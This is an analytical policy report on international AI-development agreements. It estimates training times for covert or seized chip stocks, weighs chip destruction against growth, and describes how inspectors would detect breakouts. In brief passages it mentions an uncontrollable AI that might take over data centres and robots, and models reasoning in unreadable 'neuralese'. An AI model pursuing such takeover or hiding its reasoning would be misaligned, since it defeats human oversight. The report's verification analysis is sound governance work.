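In a normal training run, the chips update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Distance alone adds little delay, since a signal crosses 4,800 kilometres of optical fibre in 24 milliseconds. Limited bandwidth between sites is a bigger problem because, with the simplest method, every site has to send an update as large as the model after each step. Epoch AI calculates that training a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 this way would take 5,000 years over home internet connections of 60 megabits a second.

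In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) distinguish distributed training, in which several large clusters work together, from decentralised training, in which a community of contributors supplies the chips. Policy debates often confuse the two. A government that requisitioned data centres would be doing distributed training, and it would lose very little speed if dedicated cables connected them.

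Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem* gives the most detailed design. It describes 23 data centres next to existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined in a ring by 4,800 kilometres of fibre and drawing 10 gigawatts in total. Each training step would take about five seconds, and exchanging results would take less than a quarter of a second. The network could carry out 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP in about 100 days and would lose at most five days to communication. At that rate, Run B would take about 200 days. The cables and switches would cost around $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the buildings.

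If this design worked, distance might be only a small obstacle, at least for a government with time to prepare. The design exists only on paper, though, and each of its links would carry 30 times as much data as a modern transatlantic cable. Companies have done more modest versions. Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model between two sites 1,000 kilometres apart. A government that requisitioned sites without the necessary cables would have to dig across many jurisdictions to lay them, or use the links it had.

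Dispersed sites can reduce the traffic between them by sharing their results less often. In one method, each site trains its own copy of the model for up to 500 steps before the sites combine their work, which cuts traffic up to 500-fold and makes the model only slightly worse. But the loss grows with the number of sites, and going from one site to eight does about as much harm as losing a third of the computing. Epoch AI extends this trend to 10,000 sites and estimates that the run would need six times as much computing for the same result, though nobody has tried it at that scale.

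### What internet-scale runs have achieved

Decentralised projects have tested these methods over the ordinary internet, but their runs are still small. At the end of 2025 the largest had used between 6 × 10²² and 6 × 10²³ FLOP, about a thousandth of the computing used to train Grok 4. In March 2026 *Covenant-72B* (2026) presented a model with 72 billion parameters, which was larger and used more computing than any earlier model trained this way. Anyone could contribute chips. On standard tests it was competitive with LLM360 K2 and models from the LLaMA family, which were trained in data centres but are well behind the frontier. A few months earlier, the network behind it was delivering about as much useful computing as 2,300 H100s in a data centre.

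Volunteer training is still far from the scale of Run A. In a more recent run, the company Pluralis trained an 8-billion-parameter model between 14 May and 23 June 2026, first on its own machines and then with anyone who wanted to join. *Agora* (2026) gives the total compute as 3.08 × 10²² FLOP, and Run A is 16,000 times larger. About 23 H100s in one room could have done the same work as the Pluralis run in the same 40 days.

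These projects have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold for frontier training. If both trends held, the projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because it doesn't expect them to get enough chips. It thinks the methods could probably work at frontier scale. A government could supply the chips that volunteers lack, so the small size of existing runs is weak evidence of what a government could do.

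MIRI examined this possibility because its draft agreement leaves groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents unmonitored. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance* (Rahman, 2026) simulates training on many such groups, extrapolating from published experiments to scales nobody has attempted. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), less than $4 billion of hardware would be enough to exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, which is the highest threshold in current regulation and a fifth of Run A. MIRI considers that cost unappealing but affordable for somebody determined to build frontier AI.

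Keeping such a network secret would be harder. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the network would need tens of thousands of small sites, each visited by technicians who might report it. MIRI also changed its draft to cap the memory of unmonitored groups of chips as well as their speed. This change nearly doubles a cheater's costs and requires five times as many sites. With these limits, plus inspections and an initial count of existing chips, MIRI thinks a cheater would be highly unlikely to keep the operation secret.

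The two findings are consistent but rest on different kinds of evidence. The simulation at least starts from experiments, while the judgment about secrecy is an argument about how people and intelligence agencies behave. That argument also assumes the agreement is already working. Where monitoring is loose, nobody has counted the chips and technicians have no protected way to report what they see, so other states would have to rely mostly on their own spies.

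A state would not have to use units that small. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, worry that sites of around 5,000 chips each could jointly carry out a large run. They expect open competition to favour a few huge data centres and a ban to push cheaters towards many smaller ones, so they would have inspectors track chips from the factory onwards and rely less on finding secret buildings.

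### Buying, renting or importing chips

A state with little computing power must first get chips, and buying them usually requires permission from the seller's government. An American rule of January 2026 limits sales of each chip model to China to half the number sold to American customers. The think tank CNAS (2026) calculates that this allows up to 850,000 of Nvidia's H200 chips, or the equivalent of nearly 900,000 if similar chips from AMD are included. An H200 computes about as fast as an H100, so a cluster of that size could finish Run A in 16 days.

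For most buyers, the slowest step would be getting the chips into a powered building, which takes about two years for an ordinary project. In the United States, requests to connect 200 megawatts or more to the grid take over 55 months, according to Epoch AI, though some companies avoid this wait by generating their own power. A small state that starts with neither chips nor a suitable building is probably at least two years away from Run A. For Run B, it would have to import more chips than most countries could pay for or power.

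Renting avoids almost all of this delay, because the tenant gets a cluster that already works. With 100,000 rented chips, Run A takes 146 days, and training is then the longest step. However, if the cloud company or its government discovers what the tenant is doing, it can end the run without sending inspectors or soldiers abroad. Loose monitoring makes discovery less likely, particularly if the tenant hides behind several companies, but months of expensive, uninterrupted computing are hard to hide from the company that bills for them.

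The time a state spends lawfully importing chips and building an ordinary data centre for them does not count towards breakout. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips beforehand to keep an unmonitored reserve. A state that did this would have spent years preparing but would still have a breakout time of weeks. MIRI and Plan A both propose tracking new chips to monitored data centres to prevent this, but tracking works only for chips made after it starts.

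### Chips that monitors never find

A state running a covert project starts with chips that its rivals have lost track of. It has to divert them, house and power them in secret, and bring in researchers it can trust. With so few chips, the longest step is usually the training, or the research if the state wants to go beyond existing models.

The AI Futures Project has made the most explicit estimate of how many chips could go missing. It estimates that investigators would trace 98.5 percent of them. *Introducing Plan A* explains that this figure assumes customer records from companies such as Nvidia and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC would lead investigators to most of the chips outside the largest data centres.

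The covert-projects supplement to the AI Futures Project's *Plan A* estimates how much AI computing power China could secretly obtain without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. It assumes that China begins diverting chips a year before the deal, that the United States carries out the plan's tracking policies, and that both act competently. With 80 percent confidence, it puts the amount between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's total. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of later detection.

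In the scenario, the covert project has less, about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, so 1.5 million would be 0.75 percent of the total and 500,000 would be 0.25 percent. The 1.5 percent that investigators fail to trace is close to the upper end of the supplement's range, which suggests that the plan's figure is cautious. All these numbers are judgments by a small team, which says its members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain very uncertain.

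The team calculates that a covert project with the missing 1.5 percent would need more than a decade to produce an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster. This is based on an estimate that a tenth of the computing makes the process six times slower, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to eight times. In the scenario, about half of the world's chips are used for AI research and development, 200 times as many as the covert project has. If the same relationship held across that gap, the covert project would be about 60 times slower and would take 15 years to make the progress that took everyone else three months. The range implied by the interval is about five to 30 years, and the relationship may not hold so far from the cases it was meant for.

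The covert project could also copy what others discover. Plan A proposes to limit this by letting legal AI advance mainly through more chips while restricting new algorithms, because algorithms, unlike chips, can leak to a secret project. A state that stole the newest model weights would also skip part of the work. The estimate of a decade therefore depends on keeping algorithms and weights secure as well as on counting chips accurately.

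Loose monitoring would leave far more chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China through 2025, despite American export controls. The median estimate of 660,000 is about 4 percent of the 15.7 million then in the world, three times the upper end of the range for a diversion under Plan A. Many of these chips probably do ordinary commercial work, so they aren't a ready-made covert project. But as Barnett points out, smuggled chips often lack the formal records investigators would use to trace them. The AI Futures Project's method depends heavily on such records.

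Barnett adds that the absolute number of missing chips can matter more than their share. Monitors who traced 98.5 percent of the chips that existed at the end of 2025 would miss about 236,000. In the scenario, tracing the same share in 2029 would leave 3 million chips untraced, enough to finish Run A in five days.

### The small run and the large one

The formula from the previous section gives the time each stock of chips would need. The times below cover only training, and they assume 40 percent utilization and chips that work together as well as they would in one building.

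| Stock of chips | H100-equivalents | Run A (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | Run B (10²⁹ FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert project in the Plan A scenario | 500,000 | 29 days | 16 years |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 (median) | 660,000 | 22 days | 12 years |
| Chinese diversion before detection (median) | 1.5 million | 10 days | 5.3 years |
| China's whole stock | 2.8 million | 5 days | 2.9 years |
| World stock at the end of 2025 | 15.7 million | 1 day | 6 months |

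Every stock in the table could finish Run A within a month. If slow links between sites made the training three times less efficient, the covert project would still need only about three months. Preparation would add time, but a state can do much of it before anybody notices.

Run B is feasible only for the largest holders. Both runs take 20 times as long with the covert project's chips as with 10 million, which adds about four weeks to Run A but more than 15 years to Run B. Dispersal therefore delays Run B far more than Run A. A government aiming for Run B has to take over most of a big country's data centres and connect them, or spend years buying chips, and it can hardly do either in secret.

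A host with a million seized chips would also need eight years for Run B, so consolidation offers a quick route to that run only where a single host has tens of millions of chips. A large power with private data centres is already about as close to Run A as it would be under consolidation. Dispersal holds back the states with few chips of their own, which might host someone else's if chips were consolidated.

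The protection against Run B also weakens as training becomes more efficient. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Run B is 200 times larger than Run A. Researchers would need about five years at the slow end, or about 16 months at the fast end, to get the capabilities of Run B from a run the size of Run A. A covert project with 500,000 chips could then reach in a month the capabilities that would take it 16 years to reach today, unless the agreement also slowed the research.

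## How the size of the chip stock changes breakout time

Consolidation changes where chips are and who watches them, but not how many exist. That number also affects breakout time, because training time falls in proportion to the number of chips a state can use, wherever it gets them.

The parts of breakout time other than training depend much less on the number of chips. A host with a million running chips might need two months for Run A, including about four weeks before training starts. With 100,000 chips and the same allowance for lost time, training would take nearly ten months and the whole attempt about ten and a half. Having a tenth of the chips therefore makes this breakout five or six times as long. For Run B, where training takes up almost all of the time, breakout would take close to ten times as long.

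An agreement can consolidate chips and still let the stock grow, freeze it or shrink it. Plan A lets it grow enormously.

### Speed stored up during a pause

Under Plan A, governments hold back new training methods from about 2030, while companies go on building data centres. In July 2026 Tom Davidson of Forethought argued that this builds up the potential for faster AI progress later. Plan A mainly addresses the danger of an intelligence explosion driven by what Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* calls a software feedback loop, in which AI designs better software for its successors. The loop needs chips to run the AI researchers and carry out their experiments. If the deal collapsed after years of construction, the loop would start with far more chips.

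Davidson takes the growth rates from the AI Futures Project's supplement. The chip stock grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then between 1.3-fold and twofold a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years of fivefold growth multiply the stock by about 125. A fourth such year and six years in the middle of the slower range then multiply it by about 80. Davidson rounds both figures to 100, so the stock grows about 10,000-fold overall.

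The second step uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that ten times as many chips make an intelligence explosion about five times faster. The hundredfold increase by 2033 is two tenfold increases, so the explosion would run 5 × 5 = 25 times faster. Four tenfold increases by 2040 would make it 5⁴ = 625 times faster, which Davidson gives as about 600. An explosion that would have lasted a year would take 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

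The arithmetic is right, but the 2040 figure is very sensitive to its inputs. The two ends of the slower growth range alone give anything from 240 to 1,600. The speed-up per tenfold increase matters even more:

| Speed-up from ten times the chips | Collapse in 2033 | A year shrinks to | Collapse in 2040 | A year shrinks to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 times faster | 3 months | 16 times faster | 23 days |
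| 3.5 | 12 times | 30 days | 150 times | 2.4 days |
| 5 | 25 times | 15 days | 625 times | 14 hours |
| 6 | 36 times | 10 days | 1,296 times | 7 hours |
| 8 | 64 times | 6 days | 4,096 times | 2 hours |

The AI Futures Project's central estimate for covert projects was six, with a range of 3.5 to eight, so Davidson's five is slightly cautious. The row for two illustrates a world in which chips hardly limit research.

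The factor expresses how far a shortage of chips holds research back. If experiments were the only bottleneck, ten times the chips would make research ten times faster. If researchers mostly had to wait for one result before planning the next experiment, extra chips would barely help. A factor of five is closer to the first case, but it is a judgment, and Davidson applies it four times in a row. Long before an explosion shrank to 14 hours, it would run into delays that chips can't remove, because each training step has to wait for the one before. If the four tenfold increases instead sped up research by factors of 5, 4, 3 and 2, the speed-up in 2040 would be 120, and the year would shrink to three days. So the figure of 600 deserves little trust, but almost any plausible factor leaves governments with weeks or less.

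A state that broke the deal would have only its own chips. Under Plan A, the American share of the stock falls from 80 percent to 35 percent, and China's rises from 8 percent to 20 percent. Using Davidson's factor, the United States could run an intelligence explosion about 350 times faster in 2040 than before the deal, and China about 1,200 times faster.

Plan A's fivefold annual chip growth may be too high. That figure depends on permitted AI speeding up the whole economy, including chip factories. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the growth of OpenAI's stock at about 2.2-fold a year, and AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projected 2.25-fold for the world. Epoch AI also estimates that every further tenfold increase in compute adds about a year to the time a project takes. But even at 2.2-fold a year, the stock would grow elevenfold in three years,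 and an explosion in 2033 would run about five times faster. Any pause that restricts software but not chip production would therefore make a later explosion somewhat faster.

Algorithmic knowledge accumulates along with chips. Under Plan A, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international consortium decides which are too dangerous to use. Anyone who broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods at once. The number of companies and countries with enough chips and know-how for a fast intelligence explosion also rises during the 2030s.

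How much this matters depends on what would have happened without the deal. If an ordinary intelligence explosion is already 99 percent likely to kill everyone, making it a hundred times faster adds little risk. Davidson contrasts this with a world in which a lack of chips would have prevented any explosion and the risk of extinction was 10 percent. In that world, the extra chips could cause the explosion that the pause was supposed to prevent. Plan A proposes destroying the chips if the deal fails, but Davidson doubts governments would do so.

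### More chips or better software

The AI Futures Project lets the chip stock grow because chips, unlike algorithms, don't leak to covert projects. If legal projects become ten times stronger by getting ten times as many chips, a covert project with a fixed stock falls ten times further behind. If they become ten times stronger through a new training method, the covert project only has to learn the method to avoid falling further behind.

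Adding chips may also be a safer way to reach capable AI. Developers with plenty of computing power can use very large models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language, which people can check. If they had less, they would be more tempted to use smaller models that reason in "neuralese", strings of numbers that nobody can read. More chips would also allow more AIs to work on safety research before the deal collapses, which the AI Futures Project's *Introducing Plan A* describes as the biggest risk of going too slowly. It cites as precedents the Iran deal and New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that expired in 2026.

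Davidson would at first do the reverse, banning construction of new data centres and chip factories while letting capabilities rise slowly through software. This leaves much less capacity for a sudden acceleration if a state breaks out. The drawback, as the AI Futures Project points out, is that software leaks. Forethought's critique suggests improving information security and favouring algorithms that only work at large scale. Developers could also design software and chips together, so that the best software would run badly on a covert project's hardware.

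Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer but leans towards software because it keeps more options open. A world that starts with few chips can build more if software turns out to be the greater danger, but reversing a build-out would mean tearing down data centres and factories worth a large part of the economy, which few governments would agree to. This is a good argument, but the software approach isn't fully reversible either, because nobody can recall a training method once it has leaked, and a covert project would keep it after the policy had changed.

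The AI Futures Project accepts in a follow-up, *Additional research for Plan A*, that a version of the plan that limited chips instead of algorithms would be easier to enforce. In the online discussion of the group's *AI 2040*, one participant thought that heavy restrictions on the chip supply might gain 15 to 30 years in many scenarios. Another doubted that governments could slow algorithmic research by more than a factor of two. This participant imagined an Indian company publishing a vague paper on a new training dataset, which European and American rivals would probably copy before American officials had worked out what was new. Governments have more practice at controlling physical objects, such as chips and factories.

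Breakout time would still shrink if the chip stock were frozen, because training keeps getting more efficient. Even if efficiency only triples each year, a frozen stock could do after four years what would take 81 times as many chips today. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven, or roughly two years of ordinary progress. This is why MIRI wants to restrict research as well as chips.

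### Destroying chips and the factories that make them

If a growing chip stock shortens breakout time, destroying chips should lengthen it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their own draft agreement. They write that as long as chips exist, a country that decided to violate the agreement might move too quickly for others to stop it. If the parties decommissioned existing chips and the supply chain, such a country might need a decade or more to build what it lacked.

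MIRI would keep the chips because people could keep using today's AI models and governments would find the agreement easier to accept. Scher and colleagues say they may not have struck the best balance, but they are optimistic that strong verification, backed by the will to enforce it, would be enough. Their draft provides for destroying only chips that owners no longer want. Inspectors would count broken and surplus chips as working until they had certified their destruction.

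Supporters of dismantling the chip supply chain point out that it depends on only a few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Samsung and Intel are perhaps a few years behind it, and the Chinese company SMIC is further back. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits, and their optics come from Zeiss in Germany. No single employee knows how to run a leading factory, so dispersing the staff would destroy knowledge that a rival couldn't easily recover. Governments could compensate the companies and offer generous prices for chips missing from the records.

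This plan's main attraction is that it would require less surveillance later. If chips remain and dangerous AI becomes cheaper to train, inspectors will have to monitor smaller and smaller groups of computers, perhaps eventually those in people's homes. Without the factories, governments would mainly have to watch a few specialised trades. The plan gets harder each year as chips and the knowledge to make them spread. TSMC also makes processors for phones and laptops, and the plan's supporters have not settled how much of the company would have to close. They argue that consumers could return to the AI hardware of a decade ago and lose little except AI.

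Chip factories affect breakout time more than the existing stock of chips does. When the stock grows 2.25-fold a year, more than half of it is less than a year old, so if it were destroyed, the surviving factories could replace over half of it within a year by repeating the previous year's output.

A participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* guessed that if the factories were destroyed too, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train leading models again. That assumes both sides also destroyed the lithography machines and the equipment for building them. Neither this guess nor MIRI's figure of a decade comes from a detailed study. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda by Barnett and Scher of MIRI, lists how long a state would need to make its own AI chips or build a data centre among its open questions. Still, even a much shorter rebuilding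 time would be far longer than the two months that a host with a million running chips might need. Other states would also almost certainly notice the construction of a chip factory.

### A hidden stock after the rest is gone

The AI Futures Project objects to destroying chips because inspectors may miss some. Under Plan A, a covert project with 100,000 chips gains little, because the legal projects have vastly more. If everyone else had given up their chips, the same 100,000 might be decisive. In its reply, the organization describes a scenario set in 2040, in which talks on restarting AI development are getting nowhere, while a covert project has made its algorithms ten or a hundred times more efficient and is a few years away from automating AI research.

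The participant who had proposed destruction was less worried, and thought that spies were over 70 percent likely to discover such a project and that governments that had destroyed their own lithography machines would probably bomb it. The participant also believed that AI chips mostly fail after about five years of use, and that the project couldn't buy new ones. The participant's last reason was that a clever AI would have few resources in a world without large data centres or robots, whereas under Plan A it might take over some of both.

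The fact that chips wear out is only partly reassuring, because a hundred thousand of them would finish Run A long before then. They would wear out before finishing Run B, but better algorithms might make Run B unnecessary.

The inventory also has to be more accurate when a country destroys a larger share of its chips. Suppose inspectors miss 5 percent of a country's chips and the country destroys half of those they counted. It keeps 52.5 percent of its original stock instead of 50, which hardly matters. If it destroys 90 percent of the counted chips, it keeps 14.5 percent instead of 10, or 45 percent more than intended. If it destroys 99 percent, it keeps 5.95 percent instead of 1, almost six times as much as intended. An undercount of 5 percent is quite possible. SemiAnalysis and Bloomberg's estimates of Huawei's chip production in 2025 differ by 50 percent, although inspectors with access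 to factory records should do better.

In this example, one state hides 100,000 of the world's 10 million H100-equivalents, or 1 percent, and the parties then destroy 99 percent of the declared chips. Training times assume 40 percent utilization, as before.

| | Before destruction | After destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Declared chips | 9,900,000 | 99,000 |
| Hidden chips | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Hidden share of all chips | 1% | 50% |
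| Run A on all declared chips | 1.5 days | 148 days |
| Run A on the hidden chips | 146 days | 146 days |
| Run B on all declared chips | 296 days | 81 years |
| Run B on the hidden chips | 80 years | 80 years |

Destroying 99% of the declared chips makes training a hundred times slower for anyone who seizes the rest, but it doesn't slow the covert project. That project goes from having one chip for every 99 declared to having slightly more than everyone else combined. The other states, which could have caught up with its Run A in two days before the destruction, would now need about as long as the project took.

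To keep the hidden share below a tenth after such a cut, inspectors would have to find about 99.9 percent of all chips. Plan A expects them to trace 98.5 percent. If a single state held the missing 1.5 percent, it would have 60 percent of the world's remaining chips.

Whether that is worse than before depends on which danger is being considered. MIRI cares about the absolute number of unmonitored chips, because it fears AI that nobody can control, whoever builds it. By that measure, the covert project is as dangerous as before, and 9.8 million other chips are gone. The AI Futures Project's objection concerns one state gaining an advantage over the others, which depends more on that state's share of all chips. A government that fears a rival's AI more than AI in general would therefore have good reason to refuse deep cuts until it trusted the inventory.

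Ending chip production and letting the existing chips wear out would avoid this jump in the hidden share, because the hidden chips would wear out along with the declared ones. The cheater's share would stay near 1 percent unless the cheater kept its chips switched off to make them last. But wear would shrink the stock far more slowly than destruction would. If a fifth of the remaining chips failed each year, about a third would be left after five years and a tenth after ten, so a host could still seize a large stock in the early years.

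## How soon other states would notice

Other governments would have plenty of time to stop a two-month training run if they learned of it on the first day, but none if they learned of it in the third month. Detection means noticing that something has changed and then concluding that it is a breach. When a host seizes a monitored facility, other states may notice within hours but argue for days or weeks about what has happened. They may not notice a covert project for months or years.

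### The signals of a seizure

The host has to deal with the inspectors immediately. Article VII of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues provides for continuous verification at declared facilities, with methods that may include on-site inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and instruments that measure power, heat and network traffic. If the host expels the inspectors, it reveals the breakout as soon as one of them can report it. If it detains them, their headquarters will notice when they miss a call, which could happen within hours if the inspectorate requires regular contact.

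Cameras and data feeds would probably stop working at about the same time. A live feed would alert monitors within seconds, but a camera that only stores its pictures would alert nobody until someone collected them. The draft cites as a precedent the IAEA, which monitors nuclear sites with more than 1,400 cameras and 400 other sensors. In December 2002 North Korea broke the agency's seals and disabled its cameras at the Yongbyon nuclear complex, and the last inspectors had left by the new year, so other states had direct evidence that the monitoring had ended.

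Customers might notice even earlier. If the host takes over a whole site, every company that rents chips there loses its service within minutes, and some of those companies may be foreign.

Power use also changes, at least if the host has to wipe the servers and reinstall their software. A site that normally draws hundreds of megawatts would draw far less for days or weeks, then return to a steady high load. Satellites can detect the heat of such a site, but neither heat nor power use shows what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to identify training from these measurements if a capable state were trying to disguise it. They see more promise in slowing the links between groups of chips. For example, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly with each other but only slowly with the rest of the building, which would let them answer users' questions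 but not take part in a large training run. A host would have to remove these limits before starting such a run, and inspectors or cameras would see it doing so.

Troop movements are a less dependable sign. War on the Rocks, a website on defence and foreign policy, calls the monitoring of computing resources "moderately transparent" because data centres and their power sources are visible from outside. Soldiers around them would be visible too, but a government taking over a building on its own soil from a cooperative company needs only a few officials with a legal order. Soldiers are more likely where the owner resists, or where a host such as Mongolia under Plan A seizes a foreign power's chips.

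Other states could learn of a seizure before it begins by intercepting the order, since the government planning it has to brief engineers, lawyers and security officers in advance. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent layers of verification, including national intelligence. States may be able to gather intelligence without anyone's cooperation, but third parties find it harder to check, and its effectiveness is unclear. A government may lose its source if it publishes an intercept, but otherwise it has to ask other governments to take its word.

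A host could also leave the monitoring in place and secretly misuse the facility, but AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that unapproved training runs would be extremely difficult to hide from on-site inspectors.

### How often inspectors need to look

Article V of the draft sets three intervals that limit how long a breach could go unnoticed. Inspection teams should be able to travel from an airport with scheduled international flights to any declared facility within 12 hours. Parties must announce any transfer of AI chips at least 14 days ahead and update their chip registers at least every 90 days.

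The 12-hour limit matters little where inspectors already work at the site, but it restricts how long a host can cite bad roads to keep inspectors away from a remote site. The 14-day rule makes every unannounced truckload of chips a breach, except for emergency transfers, which a party may report afterwards, "as soon as practicable". A host that wanted to move chips could therefore claim a fire or a threat of attack.

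The register is updated every 90 days, which is too slow to catch a seizure. About 160,000 H100-equivalents could finish Run A in 90 days, so a host that diverted that many just after one update could complete the run before the next. The register is useful against slow leakage of a few racks at a time. For anything faster, other states depend on the inspectors and cameras.

Nuclear inspectors also have to decide how often to look, and the IAEA bases its answer on conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn nuclear material into the metal parts of a bomb. The agency's timeliness goal, the longest it wants to take to detect a diversion of that material, is about the same length.

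| Material | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium | 7–10 days as metal, 1–3 weeks as a pure compound | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in spent fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The times in the two columns match only in order of magnitude. For separated plutonium, the detection goal is longer than the conversion time, so a state could finish making its bomb parts before the agency's deadline for noticing.

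Training time can take the place of conversion time for AI, and an appendix to the MIRI draft comes close to using it that way, since its deadlines for registering clusters follow training times almost exactly. Parties would register all clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and the smallest covered clusters within two years. MIRI calculates that clusters of 10,000, 1,000 and 100 chips need about 1.2, 12 and 117 days to reach the prohibited 10²⁴ FLOP, and that 16 chips need two years. Article V itself, however, allows 120 days to register all covered clusters.

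How quickly inspectors need to detect a violation by a host with a million running chips depends on what they are trying to prevent. Run A might take two months, so under the IAEA's rule of thumb they would need to detect it within weeks, which inspectors on site should easily manage. But the host could reach MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP in 42 minutes of computing, too quickly for any inspectorate to react. MIRI set that ceiling well below the level it considers dangerous, so crossing it would not yet be a catastrophe.

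Another weakness of the comparison with nuclear material is that an AI inspectorate would have to inspect more often as training becomes more efficient. The IAEA can keep its goals for decades because the chemistry of plutonium doesn't change.

### An alarm with several explanations

A host that has just expelled its inspectors has good reason to disguise its motive. It could blame a software fault for the dark cameras, say that a court had closed the site during an ownership dispute, or evacuate everyone, citing a flood or bomb threat. All of these events can also happen when no breakout is planned. In June 2022, Iran removed 27 of the IAEA's cameras in a dispute over a critical resolution by the agency's board. The removal was known worldwide at once, but it turned out to be a diplomatic move rather than an attempt to build a bomb.

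The MIRI draft sets deadlines to keep such arguments short. Under Article XI, a party that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and explain itself within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the others, they can call for a challenge inspection, and the suspected state must grant access within 24 hours. A host that meets every deadline at the last moment can therefore use up six days, a tenth of a two-month breakout, plus however long the Executive Council deliberates.

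The bigger difficulty is that a challenge inspection requires consensus in the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of its own sites, and these two hosts have the most chips to seize. To compensate, the draft has each country run its own verification effort with full access to the inspectorate's data.

A refusal would also be evidence. Baker and colleagues point out that nuclear inspectors can presume a violation when a state won't cooperate, and that an agreement could define the refusal itself as a violation. Similarly, under the MIRI draft, any unauthorised AI development beyond its limits counts as an attempt to create superintelligence, so other states don't have to prove what the host intended.

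Baker and colleagues suggest a series of increasingly severe steps for findings that remain ambiguous: a request for clarification, a focused investigation, more intrusive checks, and finally a precautionary pause, in which the host switches off some or all of its clusters while others investigate. The pause seems particularly suited to a suspected seizure because it takes away the time a host needs to finish a forbidden run, though it also costs an honest host money.

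An invented example shows how much a loss of monitoring data should worry other governments. Suppose that in a calm year, the chance that a host begins a seizure on any given day is 1 in 10,000. A seizure cuts the data feeds 95 percent of the time, while faults, storms and repairs cut them on 1 percent of other days. By Bayes' theorem, losing the feeds multiplies the odds of a seizure by 95, the ratio of those two chances. The table adds two more pieces of evidence and repeats the calculation for a crisis, starting from a daily chance of 1 in 100.

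| Evidence | Chance of seeing it in a seizure | Chance of seeing it otherwise | Probability of seizure, calm year | Probability of seizure, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | – | 0.01% | 1% |
| Data feeds fail | 95% | 1% | 0.9% | 49% |
| Inspectors can't get in | 90% | 2% | 30% | 98% |
| Host refuses to switch the chips off | 80% | 5% | 87% | 99.9% |

In a calm year, the outage alone is a false alarm 99 times out of 100, so a government would be foolish to treat it as a breakout. That assessment would change if inspectors couldn't get in, which is why those 12 hours matter. In a crisis, the same outage is about as likely as not to mean a seizure. Governments would then recognise a real seizure sooner, but they would also be more likely to mistake a storm for one.

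The later rows probably overstate the case, because they are based on the assumption that each piece of evidence is independent. A coup could cut the feeds, shut out the inspectors and leave nobody with the authority to switch off the chips, even if there were no plan to train a model.

More reliable equipment would help a lot. If backup feeds reduced innocent outages to one day in a thousand, an outage in a calm year would raise the probability of a seizure to about 9 percent instead of 0.9 percent. Having fewer sites would also help. At the original rate, a hundred monitored facilities would produce an average of one innocent outage a day, and inspectors would soon stop taking them seriously. Three facilities would produce about 11 a year, few enough for inspectors to investigate each one properly.

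### Finding chips that nobody declared

A covert project has no inspectors to expel or monitoring feeds to cut, so other states have to find it without that warning. How hard that is depends largely on the size of each site. The table gives MIRI's judgement alongside the physical signs described in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026).

| H100-equivalents at one site | Approximate power | How easy to find, according to MIRI | What an observer could see |
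|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Easy | Large buildings, substations and power lines |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Probably easy | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a fairly small building |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Unclear | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Difficult below this size | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning |

Cooling explains most of the drop between 10,000 and 1,000 chips. Cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and in the United States only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have one. A site with 10,000 chips fits into about 2,000 square metres, so towers next to it look unusual. A site with 1,000 chips is too small to justify towers.

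The evidence for a detection limit near 10,000 chips is thin. It comes from a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In its test, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on this single analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. On the other hand, the sites in the test weren't concealed. Koopmanschap and Barten don't think anyone can rule out hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if a state tries to conceal them, although hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

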